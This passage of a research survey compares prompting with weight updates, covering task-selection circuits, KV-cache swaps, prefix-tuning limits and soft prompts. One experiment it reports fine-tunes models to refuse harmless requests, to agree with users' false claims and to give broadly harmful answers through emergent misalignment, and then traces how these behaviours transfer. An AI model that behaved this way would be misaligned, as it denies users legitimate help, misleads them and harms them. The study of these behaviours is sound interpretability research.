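### When the prompt supplies a new mapping

The selection view has to explain how a model can use labels that it has never seen with these meanings. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which, for example, "foo" follows descriptions of pleasant experiences and "bar" follows complaints. They traced the computation in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters:

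1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the vector of the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model works out the class of the new sentence.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy them.

Each label token therefore works like an entry in a lookup table, with the class in its key and the label's identity in its value. To check this, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reversed the correct answer. In Qwen3 4B, copying only the label tokens' upper-layer values from the swapped prompt into the original produced 86 per cent of the swap's effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the upper-layer keys accounted for about 82 per cent of the effect.

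The model learns from this prompt which label goes with which class, but it already has the ability to recognise complaints and a general procedure for looking up labels. The selection view still applies, but in a weaker form, because the demonstrations supply information as well as selecting a task. The same is true of a prompt that contains a dictionary of invented words.

### Do instructions and demonstrations use the same signal?

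If prompts select tasks, a description of a task and examples of it might produce the same internal signal. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd and colleagues' method to instructions. They replaced the shuffled demonstrations with random text, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks.

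In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on inputs without a prompt from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. But they mostly came from different heads. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for each kind of prompt, only 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share 0.4 heads on average.

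Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. In some cases, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. The heads found with instructions helped somewhat with demonstrations, while those found with demonstrations helped less with instructions.

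Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap by choosing heads differently. They passed each head's output through the model's output layer to see which words scored highest. A head counted as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words described the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. One head in Llama 3.1 8B gave a high score to "cities" when the task was to name a capital and to "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

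On average, 73 per cent of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The rule for counting them was lenient, since a head qualified for a prompting style if it met the test on only 10 per cent of the prompts. The researchers got stronger evidence by copying the heads' average outputs into a run that contained only the new input. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not improve it. The lexical heads accounted for between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task.

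Yang, Li and colleagues also used these heads to explain why some prompts fail. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the heads more strongly, and artificially strengthening the heads' output corrected some of the failures. In one failed prompt, the examples were "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the model had to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Such ambiguous examples activated the heads for naming a country more strongly and the heads for naming a maker less.

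The two studies report different headline figures, but both found that instructions and demonstrations share some heads and that other heads are specific to one kind of prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues also present lexical heads as only part of the mechanism. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the studies selected heads. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they restored the right answer, while Yang, Li and colleagues first looked for heads whose output describes the task.

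Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split between heads chosen by effect and heads chosen by content. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, through open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice prompts. They then selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation regardless of format, and summed those outputs to make a "concept vector". In all four models, the ten best heads chosen by effect and the ten best chosen by content had at most one head in common.

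The vectors also had different effects. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B read a mixture of antonyms and French translations, ending with "salty". Adding an antonym vector changed the probability of the next token as follows:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French examples | Start of a French antonym, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
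| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

Function vectors therefore encode the prompt's format as well as the task. Concept vectors transferred better across formats, but their effects were generally smaller. Opiełka and colleagues did not test instructions, and their concept heads may not be the same as lexical heads.

The main claim of the selection view is consistent with all of this, because two different signals can start the same computation. Davidson and colleagues found some direct support for this when they took instruction vectors from models with post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions, and added them to the corresponding base models. Accuracy in three base models rose almost to the level that the same vectors produced in the post-trained versions, although the vectors had little effect on the Llama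 3.2 models. Those three base models could evidently do the tasks but were worse at turning an instruction into the right signal.

### Fine-tuning and existing circuits

The early evidence about weight updates came from studies of circuits, small sets of model components that together perform a task. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama 7B tracks objects. A typical input began "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", continued for seven boxes, and ended with "Box F contains the".

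They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama 7B. Some of the heads pass along the position of the right box in the text, and others use this position to attend to the object and retrieve it. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
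|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored about zero. In the arithmetic models, the original heads did better than the whole of Llama 7B, so fine-tuning had improved the existing circuit. Copying the circuit's activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama 7B improved its performance too. But the circuits that Prakash and colleagues found directly in the two arithmetic models were larger, with 175 heads, and roughly contained the original 72.

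In concurrent work, Jain and colleagues (2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes the abilities a model gained in pretraining. Their controlled experiments included small transformers built from explicit programs, so their workings were known in advance. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) summarise the finding by saying that fine-tuning learns a minimal "wrapper" around existing capabilities.

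Both results come from conditions that favour the selection view. Llama 7B was already right 66 per cent of the time on a task where chance is 14 per cent, and none of the fine-tuning data was about boxes. More recent work suggests the conclusion extends to some kinds of reasoning. Loos and Eberle cite Venhoff and colleagues (2026) as finding that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms the base model already has.

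### Swapping the KV cache

Loos and Eberle tested whether a fine-tuned model's activations can make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one. The prompt affects the answer only through the KV cache, so fine-tuning could change what the model stores in the cache as it processes the prompt, or how it uses the cache as it writes the answer.

To separate these, they ran one model on the prompt and gave its cache to the other. For example, they fine-tuned a model to answer English questions in German, ran it on a question, and had the base model write the answer from that cache. If the answer is in German, the altered cache is enough to produce the change in language. They also did the reverse, having the fine-tuned model write from the base model's cache. If the answer is no longer in German, the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache to produce the change.

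The experiment used three sizes of cache swap. The smallest covered every prompt token except the last, the next added the last prompt token, and the largest also added the answer tokens as the model wrote them. Swapping a cache between two copies of the same model would change nothing, so any effect must come from the fine-tuning.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Loos and Eberle trained a LoRA update for each of 12 behaviours in each model:

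- Four were response conventions: answering in German, writing only in lower case, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer.
- Four were dispositions. One was agreeing with a user's false claims. The other three were forms of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
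- Four were capabilities: turning shipping records into a particular data format, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and converting written Georgian and written Hungarian into phonetic symbols.

Conventions generally transferred to the base model with the cache. The main exception was lower case in Qwen2.5, which appeared in only about 48 per cent of answers. Dispositions also transferred substantially, but usually only if the swap included the last prompt token or the answer. In Qwen2.5, the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 7.2 per cent of open questions. The base model gave none on its own, but did so for 4.8 per cent of questions with the largest swap. Capabilities mostly did not transfer, although the phonetic tasks partly did.

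The reverse swap gave matching results. Most conventions and dispositions vanished when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, while most capabilities survived. The answers generally stayed coherent, so the behaviours did not vanish simply because the swap had broken the model. Loos and Eberle sort the results into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
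|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient in the base model** | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, agreement with false claims, step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment in Qwen, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | Data extraction, sentence parsing, both phonetic tasks |

The top-left group fits the selection view best, because the base model's weights produce fluent German or bad advice once the cache contains the right signal. In the top-right group, either the cache or the altered weights are enough. The bottom-left group needs both, and in the bottom-right group the behaviour depends on the altered weights during writing. The grouping is not exact, since data extraction and sentence parsing also got worse with the largest reverse swap, and 17 to 41 per cent of the parses repeated endlessly.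 Those models apparently need their own record of what they have written so far.

### Where the signal is in the prompt

Loos and Eberle then extended the swap one token at a time to find where the signal enters the cache. At each step, they measured how far the answer's next-token probabilities were from those of the base model and of the fine-tuned model:

closeness to the fine-tuned model = distance from base / (distance from base + distance from fine-tuned)

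If the distances are 3 and 1, the score is 0.75. The score can mislead, because a model that has moved equally far from both gets 0.5. But the results were generally consistent with the behaviour in the main experiment.

The score jumped at a few positions and changed little elsewhere. In Qwen2.5, for several conventions and two of the misaligned models, much of the change came during the system prompt, a fixed introduction stating that the model is Qwen, and little came during the user's question. The score jumped again at the template tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. The last of these tokens was especially important for dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt, and nearly all of the change for conventions and dispositions came at the template tokens before the answer.

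Unlike the questions, these tokens are the same in every training example, so gradient descent can reduce the error on all the examples by changing what the model stores at those few positions. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for behaviours that transfer, LoRA may act like a learned steering signal in the prompt. The fine-tuned model would then resemble a model with a trained prefix, except that the learned signal sits in tokens already in the prompt.

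Loos and Eberle also describe a related experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who restored aligned behaviour in misaligned fine-tuned models by giving them the base model's cache for every position before the user's question. These early positions therefore matter in more than one set of models.

### Stronger training

All the main experiments used LoRA at one fairly low learning rate, 10⁻⁵. At higher rates, fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache. The clearest data are for German in Qwen2.5, with a swap of all prompt tokens except the last:

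| Training | Learning rate | German answers by the fine-tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 10⁻⁵ | About 0% |
| LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 64% |
| LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86% |
| All weights | 10⁻⁶ | About 0% |
| All weights | 10⁻⁵ | 60–62% |
| All weights | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 97% |

Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve as LoRA at a learning rate about eight times as high, so the strength of training may matter more than the method. The rank of the LoRA update mattered only at a higher learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, German persisted in 10 to 17 per cent of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65 per cent for rank 512.

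In the other direction, the LoRA models' caches still made the base model answer in German 78 to 97 per cent of the time at every learning rate up to 2 × 10⁻⁴. At the highest learning rates, the caches produced German much less often. After full fine-tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuned model nearly always answered in German, but its cache made the base model do so only 21 per cent of the time. A LoRA run at 4 × 10⁻⁴ showed a similar drop, to 32 per cent, before training became unstable.

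These results limit how far fine-tuning can be compared to a hidden prompt, but they don't show that strong training teaches a new ability. Qwen2.5 could write German before fine-tuning. Strong training seems to add a second way to trigger German, in the weights the model uses while writing. The cache swap shows where a behaviour arises, not whether the base model could already produce it.

### Capabilities as the hard case

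Capabilities are a more serious problem for the selection view. The parsing task used 117 labels for what a speaker wants and 77 for the details of the request, and the data extraction task had its own field names, unit conversions and codes. These conventions appeared only in the fine-tuning data, not in the prompt, so the base model had no access to them. The base model could never do either task using the fine-tuned model's cache, even when fine-tuning used LoRA at ten times the usual learning rate.

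The same problem arises in circuits for arithmetic. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematical problem that models did badly on before fine-tuning, such as finding least common multiples. They estimated the importance of each connection between components in Pythia 1.4B and kept the top 5 per cent as the circuit. During fine-tuning, most components stayed in the circuit, but the connections changed two to three times as much as the components did. The changes were mainly in the middle and later layers.

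Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, whereas Prakash and colleagues found that it adds to an existing one. The comparison between components and connections is weaker evidence than it seems, because a component can stay in a circuit while most of its connections change. Still, the changes were of some practical use. When Wang and colleagues gave higher-rank LoRA updates to the layers whose connections changed most, average accuracy was 2.46 per cent higher than with standard LoRA of similar size.

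*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for new tasks, the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that control the finished model. A developer who trains only the neurons that seem important at the start may therefore freeze the ones that matter for the task. The paper's method first fine-tunes the model briefly on 1 per cent of the data, then uses the direction of change to predict which neurons will matter later.

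Whether such cases refute the selection view depends on what counts as an existing ability. If reusing old components is enough, the view fits almost any result, because fine-tuning always starts from the components that pretraining produced. A stricter test is whether the unmodified model can produce the behaviour when given the right activations. German passes this test, while sentence parsing fails it with the caches that Loos and Eberle tried. However, a cache may be able to hold more than ordinary fine-tuning puts into it. Loos and Eberle cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who trained key-value prefixes directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks without changing the model's weights.

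## What a weight update can do that a prompt cannot

A cache that Loos and Eberle didn't try might have let the base model parse sentences. More generally, could the right prompt make an unchanged model do anything that a weight update can? One research group has published two results that seem to support opposite answers. The first identifies something that no prompt can change within an attention layer, and the second shows that prompts can make a single fixed transformer compute almost any function.

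### What a prefix does to one attention layer

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two words of a short sentence. If we add a prefix token before the sentence, the head computes a score for that token too. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The prefix increases this sum but doesn't change the words' own scores. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights of the two words fall to 0.4 and 0.1, so the first word still gets four times as much attention as the second.

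Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived the effect on the head's output. Let α be the share of attention that goes to the prefix, v the prefix's value and t the output without the prefix. The head multiplies every old weight by 1 − α, so

new output = (1 − α) t + α v

If t is (2, 0), v is (0, 4) and α is 0.5, the new output is (1, 2), halfway between t and v. The sentence affects how far the output moves toward v, because α depends on the sentence's tokens, but v is the same for every sentence. The shift δ in Dherin and colleagues' theorem is therefore α(v − t) for a single head.

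With a longer prefix, v is an attention-weighted average of several values, so it can vary with the query. In LLaMA, however, Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the positions of trained prefixes in nearly the same way for every input, so v varied little.

A weight update is less restricted than a prompt. It can change the query and key matrices, and so turn attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.2 and 0.8.

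This difference makes some tasks impossible for a prefix in a one-layer model. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) uses two examples that share a token to construct a dataset that such a model can't learn with any soft prompt. As a simplified case, suppose a head outputs 1 at the shared token in one sentence and 3 in the other, and the task is to swap these outputs. The token has the same query in both sentences, so v is also the same, however long the prefix is. Moving the output from 1 to 3 requires a v of at least 3, while moving it from 3 to 1 requires a v of at most 1. No prefix can do both, but a weight update could reverse the sign of the output and add 4.

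### Sorting numbers with a prefix

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences in small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did by attending to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest digits first.

They trained other models on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every number and adding 2. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so these models did each one roughly a quarter of the time.

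| Tasks in pretraining | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after a weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| All four | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High (all weights) |
| All four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| All four | Replace each number with its count in the list | 0–1% | 92% (LoRA) |

The second and third rows fit the view that prompts select abilities learned in pretraining, and show that a prefix can also combine them. The last row shows that a lack of parameters doesn't explain the prefix's failure, since a prefix of 12 vectors scored 0 per cent with exactly as many parameters as the LoRA update.

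However, the one-layer argument doesn't fully explain this last result. The LoRA update changed only the MLPs of a four-layer model, so every query and key matrix stayed the same. The update could alter attention only by changing the vectors that later layers compare, and a prefix can change those vectors too.

### Indirect effects on later layers

A prefix in the first layer can even change which of two words gets more attention in the second. Suppose a head in the second layer scores tokens by a plain dot product. The current token's vector is (1, 1), and the vectors of two earlier words are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so their scores are 2 and 1. Suppose also that a first-layer prefix with a value of (0, 4) takes half of the current token's attention and almost none of the other words'. The current token's vector becomes (0.5, 2.5), the scores become 1 and 2.5, and the second word gets more attention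 than the first.

Petrov and colleagues analysed this effect in two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix adds terms to the attention score between two tokens, but each added term depends on only one of them. The term that compares the two tokens keeps its pretrained form and only shrinks, whereas fine-tuning can change how they are compared. Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes remain less expressive than fine-tuning in deeper models, but they did not prove it.

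Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. Yet prefix-tuning was less accurate than LoRA on three classification benchmarks when both methods added a similar number of parameters. They conclude that fixed attention patterns are not the reason for prefix-tuning's poor results.

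They blame α instead. If a long prefix takes 90 per cent of the attention, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 shrink to 0.08 and 0.02, and the head's output carries little information about the sentence. If a short prefix before a long text takes 1 per cent, it hardly affects the output.

Their own method avoids the trade-off by taking the prefix out of the softmax and adding a trained function of the query to the head's output. Across six settings with few training examples, it beat LoRA by an average of 8.1 percentage points and ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4. But a trained matrix that acts on every query is closer to extra weights than to a prompt, so these results don't show that a better prompt would have worked.

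### A prompt as a lookup table

In *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recounts hoping to prove a firm limit on prompting by finding two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts. The search failed and led to a proof of the opposite.

The 2023 paper already contained a simple version of the idea. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign a one-word answer to each one-word question. A one-word prompt can select at most three of them, because there are only three such prompts. A single soft vector can select any of the 27 in a transformer built for the purpose, because its entries can list the answers and the model can look up the right one.

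Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) extended this to continuous functions in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. They proved that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any such function to any desired precision, given a suitable prefix. The core of the proof concerns input vectors of length 1. Each prefix entry stores a location in its key and the function's output there in its value.

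Suppose the inputs lie on a circle. One prefix entry stores the value 3 at 0 degrees, and another stores 5 at 30 degrees. An input at 10 degrees has a cosine of 0.985 with the first key and 0.940 with the second. If the keys have length 10, the head's attention weights are 0.61 and 0.39, and it returns about 3.8. If they have length 100, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and it returns 3.02. With long keys, the head returns almost exactly the value of the nearest entry, so a prefix with enough entries can approximate any continuous function as closely as required.

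This is consistent with the earlier limit because the prefix leaves the relative attention among the input tokens unchanged and acts through the input's attention to the prefix. In the formula above, α is close to 1 and v varies with the query. For functions of whole sequences, the proof uses a transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to the input length but doesn't depend on the precision.

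Petrov and colleagues also softened the abstract of their 2023 paper in April 2024. They had called soft prompts and prefix-tuning strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, and they changed this to "potentially less expressive".

The universality result concerns a transformer with specially chosen weights. Petrov notes that the proofs ignore rounding errors and the normalisation of vectors in real models, and that nobody has shown whether models trained on internet text are universal in this sense. Some transformers are not. For example, if an MLP multiplies everything by zero, no prefix can restore the lost information about the input. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) adds that training may not find a suitable prefix even if one exists.

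The required prefix may also be too long to use. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that a transformer with one layer and one head can approximate a broad class of functions when given a soft prompt. It also proves that the number of soft vectors needed to memorise arbitrary datasets can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. It also proves an upper bound on the new information that a prompt of any length can provide. These results seem to conflict with universality, perhaps because Petrov's proofs assume exact arithmetic.

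### Limits of written prompts

Written prompts face further limits because they can use only real tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers using written prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers.

According to Yu and colleagues, a prompt much shorter than the task will probably not fix a transformer that fails without it, while a much longer one will probably make the transformer give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the task's avoid both problems. The effect of very long prompts resembles the one Wang, Chen and colleagues describe for prefixes, in which the prompt takes attention away from the input.

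A good written prompt may exist but be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Developers can still find useful prompts by trial and error, but a failed search is weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

### Prompting as evidence about the task

These results describe what the architecture allows. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, instead ask what pretraining makes possible. They treat pretraining data as sequences from many different tasks. A model that learned to predict such data perfectly would behave like a Bayesian predictor, which assigns a probability to each task, updates those probabilities as it reads and averages the tasks' predictions accordingly. A prompt then serves as evidence about which task is under way:

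probability of task after prompt ∝ probability of task in pretraining × probability of prompt under that task

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Coin flips make the limits of this process clear. Suppose a predictor has trained on sequences from coins of every bias between 0 and 1, all equally common, where the bias is the probability of heads. After h heads in n flips, the best prediction for the next flip is

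probability of heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

We can adapt the predictor to a coin with bias 0.2 by giving it a prompt in which a fifth of the flips are heads. After 2 heads in 10 flips, it predicts heads with probability 3/12 = 0.25. After 20 in 100, it predicts heads with probability 21/102 ≈ 0.21. A long enough prompt brings this probability as close to 0.2 as we like, and a few more flips will hardly change it.

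Suppose we want the model to expect either a coin with bias 0.2 or one with bias 0.8, each equally likely. The correct first prediction for heads is 0.5. One head makes the second coin four times as likely as the first, so the next prediction should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the prediction should be almost exactly 0.8, and it should never go higher.

No sequence of flips in the prompt produces this behaviour. The first prediction is 0.5 only if the prompt contains equal numbers of heads and tails. With an empty prompt, the predictor gives 2/3 after one head, which is close to 0.68, but 11/12 ≈ 0.92 after ten. With five heads and five tails in the prompt, it gives only 7/13 ≈ 0.54 after one more head. The predictor cannot match the mixture because its distribution over biases always has a single peak, at h/n, whereas the mixture has peaks at 0.2 and 0.8.

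Genewein and colleagues infer two general limits on prompting from this account. A prompt usually narrows the range of tasks the model expects, so it may be unable to produce a mixture of tasks even if pretraining included each of them. A prompt also can't make an ideal predictor perform a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining. They add that it is hard to tell which tasks are that new for a large language model.

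The first limit has exceptions. If pretraining had included only two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both possible. A prompt could also specify any mixture if the predictor treated the start of a sequence as a program that describes the rest. Genewein and colleagues consider that case artificial for current pretraining. But a language model can read a sentence such as "the coin favours either heads or tails", so instructions in English may be less limited than sequences of flips.

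### Soft prompts and weight updates on coin flips

Soft prompts fall outside the Bayesian theory because their vectors don't correspond to any sequence of flips, so Genewein and colleagues tested them. They pretrained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias. They then used sequences of 50 flips to adapt each network to a target, through either a six-position prefix or a weight update. They tried all 64 sequences of six flips to find the best prefix made of actual flips.

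| Transformer | Target | Best six real flips | Soft prompt | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | One coin, bias 0.2 | Not optimal | Optimal | Most worked very well |
| Pretrained | Mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 | Not optimal | Better than no prompt, but not optimal | Optimal with LoRA or full fine-tuning |
| Untrained | Mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 | Ineffective | Close to optimal | LoRA very effective |
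| Untrained | Coins of every bias | Ineffective | Close to optimal | LoRA very effective |

The first row shows how much more a soft prompt can convey than real tokens. After six flips with one head, an ideal predictor would assign heads a probability of 2/8 = 0.25, still with high uncertainty about the bias. The soft prompt put the network into a state that no six flips could produce, and the network's predictions remained good for up to 200 flips, four times the length used to train the prompt.

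Even with 25 soft vectors, the pretrained network still did not produce the mixture, although a weight update could produce it. The theoretical limit therefore held in practice for inputs that the theory doesn't cover. The evidence comes from experiments on two small networks, so it can't rule out that another soft prompt would have worked.

The untrained transformer had no abilities from pretraining, so it is harder to reconcile with the view that prompts only select such abilities. Attention averages over earlier tokens even with random weights, and that may be most of what predicting coin flips requires. But the soft prompts for this transformer became much worse after 50 flips, and soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

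Harder tasks seem to need pretraining. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefix-tuning a GPT-2 model with random weights did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

### How much a soft prompt can do in a large model

Larger models provide a more practical test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, started from models that had gone through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful answers. For each one, they took the version from before RL, froze its weights and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on the RL model's answers. They measured how much of the gain the prompt recovered:

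recovery = (score with soft prompt − original score) / (score of RL model − original score)

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, one model scored 24.90 per cent before RL and 44.05 per cent after it. The soft prompt raised the original model's score to 45.65 per cent, recovering 108 per cent of the gain from RL. Soft prompts recovered at least 90 per cent of the gain in 22 of 23 combinations of models and tasks in mathematics, coding and multi-step computer work.

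The prompts could be quite short. In a separate experiment with a mathematics model based on GPT-OSS 20B, a prompt of 2 vectors recovered 51 per cent of the gain, 32 vectors recovered 90 per cent and 256 recovered 93 per cent, but recovery fell to 88 per cent with 512. For the same model, Zhang and colleagues compared a soft prompt with a LoRA update that had about 10 per cent more parameters. The two methods recovered almost the same share of the gain, 96.1 per cent for the soft prompt and 95.7 per cent for the LoRA update.

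These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues used scores on the test itself to choose the best stage of training for each prompt. Some gains from RL were also so small that the recovery percentages are unreliable. Still, the results show that the failures in small transformers don't extend to every improvement that developers make by changing weights.

The selection view also predicts them if, as Venhoff and colleagues found, RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning abilities it already has. Conventions that appear only in the training data, such as the labels in Loos and Eberle's parsing task, are a harder test of that view.

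### Where soft prompts lie among word vectors

Every vector in a soft prompt occupies the same space as the starting vectors of real tokens, so an obvious way to interpret one is to find the nearest word. Lester and colleagues tried this in 2021 and found that the five words nearest to a trained vector were often closely related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors did not have such neighbours. The researchers took this as a sign that the trained vectors were learning word-like meanings, although the nearest words made little sense as a sequence.

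Khashabi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can describe one task while the prompt makes the model do another. They trained soft prompts to perform one task while keeping their vectors close to the words of an arbitrary text, which could even describe a contradictory task. These prompts performed within about 2 per cent of the best unrestricted soft prompt of the same size.

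Zhang and colleagues found in November 2026 that a prompt vector can also move far during training without its nearest word changing. They started each vector as a copy of a random token's vector and examined the trained prompts of six models. In every model, 84 to 100 per cent of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word. But in five of the six, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting token had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34, an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

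This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has many directions that are far from every word vector. If 100,000 word vectors pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, even the closest of them to a given vector would typically have a cosine below 0.1. Training could add a component to a soft vector at right angles to its starting value and more than three times as long, and the result would still have a cosine of 0.3 with the starting token, which would remain the nearest by a wide margin. Real word vectors aren't randomly arranged, but the example shows why the nearest word may reflect where training began more than what training added.

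In the sixth model, the GPT-OSS mathematics model, the vectors hardly changed direction, with a median cosine of 0.999, though their lengths may have changed because cosine ignores length. The prompt still had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the next-token probabilities of the original model and the RL model. The soft prompt closed 86.8 per cent of this gap, while the starting vectors closed only 2 per cent. Small changes in direction can therefore have large effects, so the distance a vector has moved doesn't measure its effect on the model either.

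The changes to the 256 vectors lay in fewer directions than random changes would, with an effective rank between 44 and 157. This suggests that the vectors didn't all learn separate things, but it doesn't show what they learned.

InSPEcT, a method from Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), uses the model to interpret a soft prompt. It runs the soft prompt through the model and copies the resulting representations into a second run, in which the model generates a description. The descriptions often identified the task correctly, and they became more accurate as the prompt's performance improved. The method takes account of how the model's layers process the soft prompt's vectors together, which a nearest-word search does not. However, a correct description of the task doesn't show how the soft prompt makes the model do it.

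A written description of what a soft prompt does may not work as a replacement for it. The GPT-OSS soft prompt made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model questioned its intermediate results more often. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same effect with written instructions, one of which told the model to question and check each intermediate result. The best instruction closed only 2.1 per cent of the gap. They tried only two such instructions and a neutral one, so a better instruction may exist.

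To find out how the soft prompt worked, researchers restricted which tokens could attend to it. 80 per cent of the improvement remained when only the answer tokens could attend to it, and 33 per cent when only the tokens before the answer, including the question, could. The prompt therefore worked mainly by changing how the model wrote the answer, and less by changing how it read the question.

They then gave every answer token the same average of what the tokens had received from the soft prompt at one early layer. This reduced the share of the improvement that remained from 80 to 28 per cent. Different tokens were evidently receiving different information from the prompt, so a single vector added at that layer could not have replaced it. In the terms of Petrov and colleagues' formula, v varied with the query, which it had barely done for the shorter prefixes in LLaMA. The masking results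 come from one soft prompt and 60 answers, and Zhang and colleagues gave no confidence intervals.

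## Whether a difference in geometry shows a difference in mechanism

How far a soft prompt's vectors move during training is a poor guide to what they do. Geometric comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning raise a similar doubt. The argument that relies on them has four steps:

1. Two methods give a model similar accuracy on a task.
2. The model's representations of the same inputs differ between the two methods on some geometric measure.
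3. The measure tracks what the model uses to produce its answers.
4. Therefore, the two methods work through different mechanisms.

Kirsanov and colleagues reason roughly like this about soft prompts and written prompts.

### What similar accuracy leaves open

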